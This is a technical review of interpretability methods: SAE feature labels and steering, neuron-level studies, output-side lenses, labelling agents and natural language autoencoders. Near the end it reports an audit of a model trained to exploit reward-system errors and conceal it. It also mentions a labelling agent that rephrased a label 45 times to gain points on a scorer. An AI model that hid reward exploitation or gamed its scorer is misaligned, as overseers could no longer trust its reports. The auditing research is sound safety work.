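SAE steering could score low because a feature has a strong effect that its label gets wrong, or because the feature has little useful effect under any label. One of Jørgensen and Hansen's examples is a clear case of the first. With an "ornithology" feature active, the model wrote that Walt Disney started life as a "mousey-looking bird" among finches and sparrows. The judge gave this 0 for the concept. The feature worked, but "birds" would have been a better label.

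The best evidence on weak features comes from Arad and colleagues, who kept AxBench's labels and removed features with low output scores. The table gives the scores for Gemma 2 9B:

| | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, reported by AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, rerun by Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, only features with output scores of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| LoRA, reported by AxBench | 0.602 | 0.580 |

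In layer 20, filtering closes 0.253 of the original gap of 0.411 between SAE and LoRA, or 62%. In layer 31, it closes only 0.083 of 0.440, or 19%, while rerunning the experiment alone closes 56%. Arad and colleagues suggest that different instructions or an unstable judge caused the change on rerunning. The benchmark's scores vary too much between runs to show precisely how much of the gap each cause explains.

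The filtering figures also reflect factors other than weakness. The filtered average covers only the concepts whose features passed the filter, which may be easier, while LoRA's average covers all of them. The output score would also reject the "primary" feature, whose problem is partly that it promotes an unexpected word.

The output test by Gur-Arieh and colleagues gives the cleanest comparison for wrong labels because it changes the label and keeps the feature the same. Better labels raised estimated recognition from 24% to 35%. This suggests that labels matter, but that most features in the sample had effects too weak or too vague for a judge to identify from any single label. The test doesn't measure steering quality, so its percentages can't be subtracted from AxBench's gap.

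Jørgensen and Hansen come closest to separating the two faults. They compared features chosen by their procedure with random features, using Neuronpedia's labels for both, and the chosen features steered better. This held even without the output-score filter, which made only a modest difference. So choosing better features helps when the source of the labels stays the same. But the procedure favours features that closely track a recognisable topic, and Neuronpedia's labels may also be more accurate for those features.

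The evidence supports both explanations. Feature selection probably accounts for more of the gap in layer 20, but it is unclear which explanation accounts for more in layer 31. Other results also suggest that the features contribute to the gap. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) reports that 2.7% of selected features in layer 20 of a 9B model never responded within the tested range of strengths, compared with 46% in layer 36. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2026) reports that features from a different decomposition of MLP activations steer better than SAE features. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) finds that picking the features most correlated with a behaviour is not the best way to steer toward it.

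A direct test would steer each feature once and have a judge score the resulting texts against both the feature's input-side label and its output-side label. If only the output-side label scores well, the feature had the wrong label. If both score badly, the feature is weak or has an effect that neither label captures.

### Two labels, each with its own evidence

A record with a single label field cannot hold what these experiments found. For the "primary" feature, it could hold this:

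| Field | Input side | Output side |
|---|---|---|
| Label | The word "primary" | Continues as if "primary" had just appeared, often with "school" |
| Source | Texts on which the feature fires | Text written while the feature was amplified |
| Evidence | 82% of its strongest activating tokens are on its list of favoured tokens | One continuation at each of three strengths |
| Still needed | A test on weaker activations and similar words | More prompts, several seeds and a random-feature control |

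There is much less evidence for the output label than for the input label, and a reader would not notice this if the record joined the two into one sentence. Combined labels score well, so they are worth keeping as a third entry, with a note of what information the explainer was given.

A label for a feature's effect on the output should also include the sign and strength of the edit, since Gemma's feature 3997 changes the style of an answer at one setting and ruins the text at another. A label from vocabulary projection should be marked as a prediction from the weights until someone has tested it by changing the feature. Even a tested label describes only what an edit does, and the patching illusion shows that the model may not normally use the feature that way.

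If a feature has no output-side label, the field should contain either "not tested" or the test result, such as "no effect found between strengths 1 and 20 on 50 prompts", because only the second is a reason to choose another feature.

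## Newer ways of describing neurons and activations

Most of the labels examined so far come from one procedure, in which an explainer reads texts that activate an SAE feature. Some of their faults may come from this procedure rather than from labeling in general. The features come from a network added to the model, and the explainer cannot run experiments and has not been trained for the task. Researchers have since changed each of these conditions, and their results are the best evidence so far that short descriptions can be reliable.

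### The case for neurons

Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay of October 2026, argues that the field gave up on neurons too early. In most current language models a neuron has two input vectors, g and u, and its activation is

a = SiLU(g · h) × (u · h)

SiLU turns strongly negative numbers into almost zero and leaves strongly positive ones almost unchanged, so g acts as a gate. If g · h is 4 and u · h is −2, SiLU gives 3.93 and the activation is 3.93 × −2 = −7.86. The neuron then adds −7.86 times its fixed output vector w to the residual stream. A neuron's activation can therefore be strongly positive on some texts and strongly negative on others, and Cammarata counts these two "poles" separately.

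Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a rater for *Towards Monosemanticity* could not form a hypothesis about the median neuron of a small model. OpenAI's labelling project, which Cammarata started, also in 2023 found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. These results can't be compared directly because the models, tools and standards differ.

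Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to "recursive generalization", in which what a neuron detects spreads step by step to related things during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself". A neuron like this can be hard to label even though each step makes sense, because someone who read the label "the letters 'iy'" wouldn't expect it to fire on "do it yourself". The number of things a neuron detects also depends on how many weak activations one includes. A Titanic neuron fires weakly on other voyages and on steam engines, and Cammarata treats the 90% figure as a rough guide for reasons like this.

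### Goodfire's neuron study

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to the essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its MLP layers consists of many small MLPs called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. At every token, the researchers kept the strongest 7.8% of activations in the chosen experts and set the rest to zero. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, rose by only 2.9%.

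This result partly answers the earlier criticism of labels based on strong activations. If the model barely uses a neuron's weak activations, a description that leaves them out loses little. But an average over ordinary text can't show whether some rare behaviour depends on the weak activations.

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) independently found that neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features, and used neurons to trace circuits.

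*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply to Goodfire, repeated the sparsity test on 23 open models, allowing each the same 2.9% rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the number needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000, because the largest model has 36 times as many neurons. Explaining a single prediction therefore requires examining more neurons in a larger model, even if each has a good label.

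Goodfire's figure also leaves out the shared expert, which processes every token and which Tigges and colleagues did not prune. inneratom-ai included the shared expert's neurons and calculated that the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule. Ranking all the neurons together lowers the required share to 12%.

Sparsity alone does not make neurons readable, since a neuron that rarely fires could still fire on unrelated things. Tigges and colleagues therefore traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron on a given text and which later neurons use its output. They call this a subcircuit, and they cluster each neuron's subcircuits into modes. Texts on different subjects can belong to the same mode if the network processes them the same way. Most neurons had a single mode, or one mode with far more causal effect than the others. One example is a Colorado neuron with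 a rare tornado mode.

The study also includes random directions as baselines. These baselines matter because any direction has texts that activate it most, and a clustering method will find groups among those texts. Showing that neurons are natural units therefore requires measuring how much they differ from random directions, as in the comparison of trained and random networks.

Research agents then ran experiments on the neurons and wrote descriptions, which the team tested in four ways:

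- **Detection.** Given the description, a judge model predicted whether the neuron would fire on a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternatives were random text.
- **Simulation.** The judge predicted strong activations token by token. Putting these predictions in place of the ablated neuron recovered 73% of the damage that a simulation could restore.
- **Input synthesis.** Texts written from the description made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.
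- **Mode classification.** This test concerns the separate modes of one neuron, which a single overall score can hide.

The simulation result is the most impressive because it measures the effect on the model rather than agreement with a list of activations. However, it covers only strong activations, and the 73% is relative to the best possible simulation. If ablating a neuron raises the loss by 0.010 and the best possible simulation would reverse 0.008 of that increase, a score of 73% means the description reversed about 0.0058, or 58% of the increase.

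Detection against random text is easier, for the same reasons as with SAE features. Suppose 2% of the texts that activate the Colorado neuron are about tornadoes elsewhere. The label "Colorado" fits none of these, but it still gets a balanced accuracy of 0.99 if it fits all the other activating texts and none of the random ones. Input synthesis, like generation scoring, can favour labels that are too narrow.

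### Which texts the neurons are read on

*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a forum post by testingthewaters (2026), objects that the choice of texts may decide how readable neurons look. People turn to interpretability when a model does something unexpected, so descriptions that work on familiar documents may fail where they would be most useful. The post proposes tests on patterns the model has to learn within the prompt, random strings of words, tokens that cause odd behaviour, system prompts and attempts to get around a model's safeguards. It also suggests that an explanation should predict the model's behaviour better than the prompt alone does.

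Nobody has run these tests on Goodfire's descriptions, so the objection is about missing evidence, not a known error. It is plausible because the scores of SAE labels changed considerably with the corpus.

A mixture-of-experts model has a version of this problem built in, because its router determines which tokens reach each neuron. inneratom-ai found that expert neurons look unusually selective, but only on the tokens that the router sends them. In two other models, sorting the same tokens with an ordinary clustering method made neurons look almost as selective, so much of the apparent selectivity there comes from the sorting. The group has not yet checked this in Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token's identity.

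### Reading what a neuron writes

Two posts from Anthropic describe neurons by their outputs. A neuron always writes along the same vector w, so it can be described by the words that vector promotes. Vocabulary projection scores the words as W_U × w, which skips all the later layers. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, includes an estimate of what those layers do. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduced the J-lens to find the concepts a model is "poised to verbalize".

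Elie, in *J-space, open models*, describes the measurement as a nudge: change the residual stream slightly at layer ℓ and record how the final layer moves. The average response over many positions and prompts is a matrix J_ℓ, and the token scores for a neuron's output vector are

W_U × J_ℓ × w

Suppose w is (1, 0), and the later layers turn a nudge of (1, 0) into (0.2, 0.9) on average. If the unembedding row for "the" is (1, 0) and the row for "John" is (0, 1), vocabulary projection gives "the" a score of 1 and "John" a score of 0. The J-lens gives them 0.2 and 0.9, so it identifies the neuron as one that promotes "John".

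*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) gives a real example, neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. It promotes "John" both when the answer is the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it is the author of the fourth Gospel. Its automatic description, written from the texts that activate it, doesn't mention John. The neuron seems to mix software with scripture when judged by its inputs, but it has the same effect on the output in both cases.

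The sign matters too. This neuron's gate opens only when its activation is negative, so in practice it adds −w. Applying the lens to w would therefore give the words that the neuron suppresses.

Shone and Dunlap sampled many cases and found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of them or fewer. This is encouraging for output-side labels, but a neuron could still have two meanings if it adds one concept when positive and another when negative, and its label would have to cover both. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the network, so an output-side label depends less on the neuron's layer than the findings on vocabulary projection suggested.

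A J-lens reading still gives the words that a vector tends to promote on average over many texts, and a neuron may do something else in a particular text. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report in *Circuits Updates* that some token positions contribute gradients bad enough to corrupt this average. Their improved version, the J++ lens, groups the activations at each layer, fits a separate matrix to each group and learns how to weight the groups, mostly by discarding the bad groups. A label based on a J-lens reading should therefore specify the lens and its version, much as an input-side label should specify its corpus.

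In the second post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested whether these descriptions help someone pick a useful neuron. A Claude agent or a similarity search chose neurons based on the passages that activated them most, their automatic descriptions and their J-lens readings. As detectors of harmful text, the chosen neurons generally did better than keyword or similarity search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. As steering vectors, they worked about as well as trained methods.

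The steering result contrasts with *AxBench*, where SAE features chosen by label steered poorly. Two likely reasons are that the neuron selection used evidence about outputs as well as inputs, and that it needed only a few good neurons of the 458,752 in Llama 3.1 8B. The result therefore supports using descriptions to search for neurons to steer with, but it doesn't show that a typical neuron's description predicts the effect of steering with it.

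Readers will soon have many more neuron labels to judge. According to Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* (2026), the website added 8.6 million neurons from nine models in November, along with 1.3 million explanations from the community.

### Agents that test their own labels

A conventional explainer sees a fixed set of examples and answers once. An agent can choose its next experiment. Parkhamchuk and Payne built one for SAE features in layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, and it works much as a person does on Neuronpedia:

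1. It collects the strongest activating texts, others from across the activation range, and the tokens that the feature promotes.
2. It forms a hypothesis.
3. It writes new texts to test the hypothesis and runs them through the model. Some should activate the feature, some should not, some come in pairs that differ in one element, and some are attempts to refute the hypothesis.
4. It can steer with the feature and compare the output with normal text.
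5. It scores the label with delphi, EleutherAI's library, and revises it.

In one case, the examples suggested that a feature responded to the word "video". The agent wrote sentences about music videos, found that they did not activate the feature, and concluded that it responds to recorded evidence. A one-shot explainer could not have made this correction, because it can't test sentences beyond its examples.

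The project began with a check of delphi's own labels. Parkhamchuk and Payne judged the first 50 features of the dictionary by hand and found fault with 19 labels, or 38%:

| Fault | Labels | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Too broad or too narrow | 7 | A list of tokens that misses a paragraph-break pattern |
| Describes the input of a feature better explained by its output | 7 | A feature that anticipates words related to applications |
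| Wrong | 2 | "Short substrings" for tokens that end in "u" |
| Unclear or too long | 3 | 89 words where 14 would do |

With 50 features, the 95% margin of error is about 13 percentage points. The last row also concerns how readable the labels are, rather than whether they are true. Even so, a third of the labels would have misled someone about what the feature does.

The team then compared delphi, the agent and human interpretability experts on 27 features. The experts could test prompts and steer. Claude Haiku 4.5 both wrote the machine labels and did the scoring.

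| Label from | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% |
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% |

The project's summary lists scores of 58% for the experts, 82% for the agent and 84% for delphi. The first figure is for detection alone and the other two are averages, so the gap on the same measure is smaller, though still large. The agent's extra experiments cost $0.39 to $1.70 per feature and did not improve the score. Labelling a dictionary of 16,384 features this way would cost about $6,400 to $28,000, compared with about $3 at the rate Paulo and colleagues reported for their simpler method.

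### A ceiling or a poor measure

Parkhamchuk and Payne consider two explanations. The features may limit how good a label can be, because splitting, absorption and mixed meanings leave many of them with no accurate one-sentence description. Or the score may not rise when labels improve. They take the experts' low scores as weak evidence for the first explanation.

The evidence for a ceiling comes from another of their results, in which they sorted features by the share of total activation that falls on the single most common token. The best label for each feature scored 91.6% on average where that share was at least half, and 76.7% where it was below a tenth. This fits the idea that some features are harder to describe whatever the method, although each group has only five features.

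The experts' scores are evidence against a ceiling, which would limit every method and so should bring the three scores together. The experts scored far below the automatic methods, even on the features with the most concentrated activity, where they averaged 70.0% and delphi averaged 89.5%. Either the experts' labels were worse or the scorer could not use them.

The results for one feature suggest that the scorer was at fault. Delphi's label, "The phrase 'so far'", got 97.5% on detection, while the expert's label, which covered "so far", "thus far" and "to date", got 59%. Every text that fits the first label also fits the second, so a careful scorer would do worse with the expert's label only on inactive texts that contain "thus far" or "to date", and random texts seldom contain either. The 38-point drop is hard to explain unless the scorer misapplied the expert's label.

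Detection scores are also low for true descriptions of the output, because detection does not test whether a label describes what the model will write next. For the feature that anticipates words related to applications, the expert's label scored 55% and delphi's description of the input scored 85.5%.

The agent rarely used its steering tool, because steering does not improve detection or fuzzing scores. On one feature it tested four theories in five rounds, then rephrased the label 45 times to try to gain two points. A simple script that tried several labelling strategies and kept the highest-scoring result beat both delphi and the agent. The script did not investigate anything, so a better score is not evidence of a better investigation.

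Each explanation probably holds for some features, but the case for a poor measure is stronger. Even if the measure is poor, the experts' labels weren't necessarily better. Parkhamchuk and Payne judged them better by their own five criteria, and nobody outside the project has rated the labels without knowing who wrote them.

### Grading an agent against published answers

If automatic scores are unreliable, researchers can instead check whether an agent's conclusions match published research. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) tried this with circuits in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*. Their agent, built on Claude Opus 4.1, received the components of six known circuits and had to work out what each component does, using attention patterns, patching and a projection onto the vocabulary. It made 6,382 tool calls, about 14 per component. As in the test with SAE features,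 a one-shot system that saw a fixed set of results did about as well as the agent.

Agreement with experts was hard to interpret. Earlier researchers had called one head in Pythia-160M a previous-token head, which attends to the token just before the current one. The agent's experiments did not consistently show this. When Haklay and colleagues tested the head on 150 ordinary texts, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. Scoring by agreement with experts would have marked an agent right for repeating the published label and wrong for reporting the mixed behaviour.

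The agent may also have memorised the published answers. When asked, Claude listed the heads in GPT-2's name-task circuit and their roles without any experimental results. During the analysis, though, it showed no sign of recognising the task, and most of its explanations didn't use the original terms. To test how much the agent relied on evidence, Haklay and colleagues mixed its experimental results with shuffled values. Accuracy fell substantially once the noise exceeded 70%, so memory alone doesn't explain the agent's success. Below that level accuracy hardly changed, which could mean that the agent was relying on memory or that it could still detect the pattern despite the noise.

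They propose a measure that needs no expert answers. If two attention heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should leave the model's predictions nearly unchanged. They measured the change in predictions for every pair of heads, then checked whether heads the agent had grouped together were easier to exchange than heads from different groups. The score runs from −1 to 1. On GPT-2's name task, the experts' groups scored 0.21, random groups −0.28, the agent's groups 0.03 on average, and the one-shot system's groups −0.08.

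The measure can show that a grouping is bad, but it does not test the group's label, because two interchangeable heads remain interchangeable even if both are labeled wrongly. Its rank correlation with expert agreement also differed between models, at 0.74 on GPT-2's name task and 0.03 on the same task in Pythia.

### Models trained to describe activations

Labels for single features suit a researcher who wants to know what a component does in general, but an investigator often wants to know what a model represented at one moment, such as just before it ignored a tool's output. Demand for this kind of description is growing. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team had moved away from fully decomposing models, toward monitoring them and investigating specific incidents.

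Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, developed a tool for this purpose. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) resembles an SAE with text in the middle instead of a sparse code. It consists of two language models that start as copies of the model under study:

- The **verbaliser** receives one activation vector h and writes a description z of a few paragraphs.
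- The **reconstructor** receives only z and tries to produce h again.

Training lowers the average squared distance between h and the reconstruction. The verbaliser writes several descriptions of the same vector, and reinforcement learning makes it more likely to write the ones that reconstruct well. The reconstructor meanwhile learns from the new descriptions. The usual summary is the fraction of variance explained:

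FVE = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance of h from its mean)

If the average squared distance of activations from their mean is 0.50 and the mean squared reconstruction error is 0.15, the fraction of variance explained (FVE) is 1 − 0.15/0.50 = 0.70. A reconstruction that always predicts the mean has an FVE of 0.

Training from scratch did not work well. The verbaliser had never received an activation as input and wrote nonsense, and in some early runs the text became garbled while the FVE rose. The team therefore first trains both models on Claude's summaries of the source texts. This warm start gives an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

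The best argument for NLAs is that they have led investigators to findings they could then confirm. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. NLA descriptions mentioned that other language well before the answer began, and suggested that the model assumed the user was a native speaker. The team later found faulty training examples that paired a prompt translated into English with an answer in the original language.

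### Good reconstruction from false descriptions

The training signal does not reward a description for being true. Suppose the verbaliser writes "Portugal" whenever a text concerns Latin America, and the reconstructor learns to turn "Portugal" into the activation for Latin America. The reconstructor would then reproduce the activation very accurately from a false description.

The forum post *how robust are natural language autoencoders* reports an experiment that produced nearly this result. The researchers trained two NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B with the same code. One had an ordinary warm start, and for the other's warm start they told Claude to write false statements about each text. Claude Opus 4.8 then split the resulting descriptions into claims and compared each claim with the text.

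| Warm start | FVE before RL | FVE after RL | True claims before RL | True claims after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary summaries | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| False statements | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The second NLA reconstructs activations almost as well as the first, although 99.3% of its claims are false. Reinforcement learning also made the ordinary NLA less truthful while its reconstruction improved.

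The false descriptions could work partly because Claude usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, even when it invented everything else, and that word carries much of the information. An NLA trained only on the final paragraph of each description, which concerns the last token, reached an FVE of 0.67. The other claims may help because they relate to the text in a consistent way, as "Portugal" does in the invented case.

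Reinforcement learning removes text that doesn't help reconstruction. In another run, every warm-start description ended with a call for the destruction of Carthage, and that sentence disappeared within 100 training steps. But a false claim can remain if it helps reconstruction.

These were small NLAs for a fairly old model, and Anthropic's are more accurate. According to the post, 64% of the Opus 4.6 NLA's claims about a text's theme were true, compared with 28% of its claims about named entities and 24% of those about details. Its FVE was 0.61, lower than that of the less truthful Qwen NLA, so a higher FVE does not show that one NLA is more truthful than another.

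A claim that is false about the text could still describe what the model represented, since models make mistakes too. But a reader can't check such a claim against the text, so it needs separate evidence.

### Checking an NLA's claims

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first checked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so the reconstructor seems to use the meaning of the text rather than its particular wording. This check would not catch the Portugal code, because "Portugal" survives translation.

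They also deleted claims one at a time. On average, removing a true claim damaged the reconstruction more than removing a false one, but the difference was too noisy for judging single claims. Repetition is a more practical guide, since a claim that appears in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens is more likely to be true. General themes are also more reliable than details.

The strongest checks use interventions. Given a first line of verse ending in "grab it", Opus 4.6 tends to end the next line with "rabbit", and the NLA's description of the line break already mentions a rabbit. The team changed the description to a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor and took the difference Δ between the two vectors. They then steered with it at that one token:

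h′ = h + α‖h‖ × Δ/‖Δ‖

When the edit was strong enough, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, though it worked only about half the time. This result is weaker than it looks, because a vector built from text about a mouse might make the model write "mouse" anywhere.

A second experiment avoids this weakness. The system prompt implied that even numbers earn a reward, the user asked for an odd number, and the model usually gave an even one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and steered with the difference. This produced odd answers more often than steering with a random vector did, and every answer was still a number. Since the edit mentioned no particular answer, this is good evidence that the description captured something that influences the choice. Like any steering result, it does not show that the model normally uses that exact direction.

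The NLA also helped in an audit of a model that researchers had trained to exploit known errors in its reward system and to hide this. Auditing agents with an NLA could identify the cause without access to the training data, whereas SAEs did not reliably help. However, the verbaliser began as a copy of the audited model, so it may have drawn on information about the model's training in its own weights, and mentioned that training even when the activation contained little about it. This may not matter to an auditor, since the hint was correct, but it is a serious problem for anyone who wants to know what one activation represents.

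### From activations back to features

An NLA describes a whole activation, in which dozens of SAE features may be active at once, so it is awkward to use for labeling a single feature. A small experiment tested NLA-based labels for 40 features of Gemma 3 27B. For each feature, the NLA described the activations at the tokens where the feature fired most strongly, and a language model condensed these descriptions into a label. On detection and fuzzing, these labels scored about the same as labels written directly from the activating texts.

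However, both kinds of label scored close to chance, so the comparison gives little evidence about which is better. The test texts may partly explain the low scores. For one feature, the top three texts were about the online shop Redbubble, while weaker ones included a software release note and an article about an Indian bandit, which nobody could have predicted from a label based on the strongest examples.

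Feng (2026), in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, avoids the problem of false descriptions by training a model to write texts that should strongly activate a given direction, instead of describing the direction. The training signal is the cosine similarity between the direction and the activations that the texts cause. Anyone can check a text by running it through the model under study, which isn't possible for a claim about what a model is thinking.

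A version based on Qwen3.6-27B activated 89% of SAE features it had not seen in training, and reproduced unseen activations better than an NLA or a corpus search. It could replace the first steps of the labelling pipeline, especially for rare features that a corpus search misses. But the texts are chosen for strong activation, so they have the same bias as a list of top examples, and a person or a language model still has to decide what they have in common.
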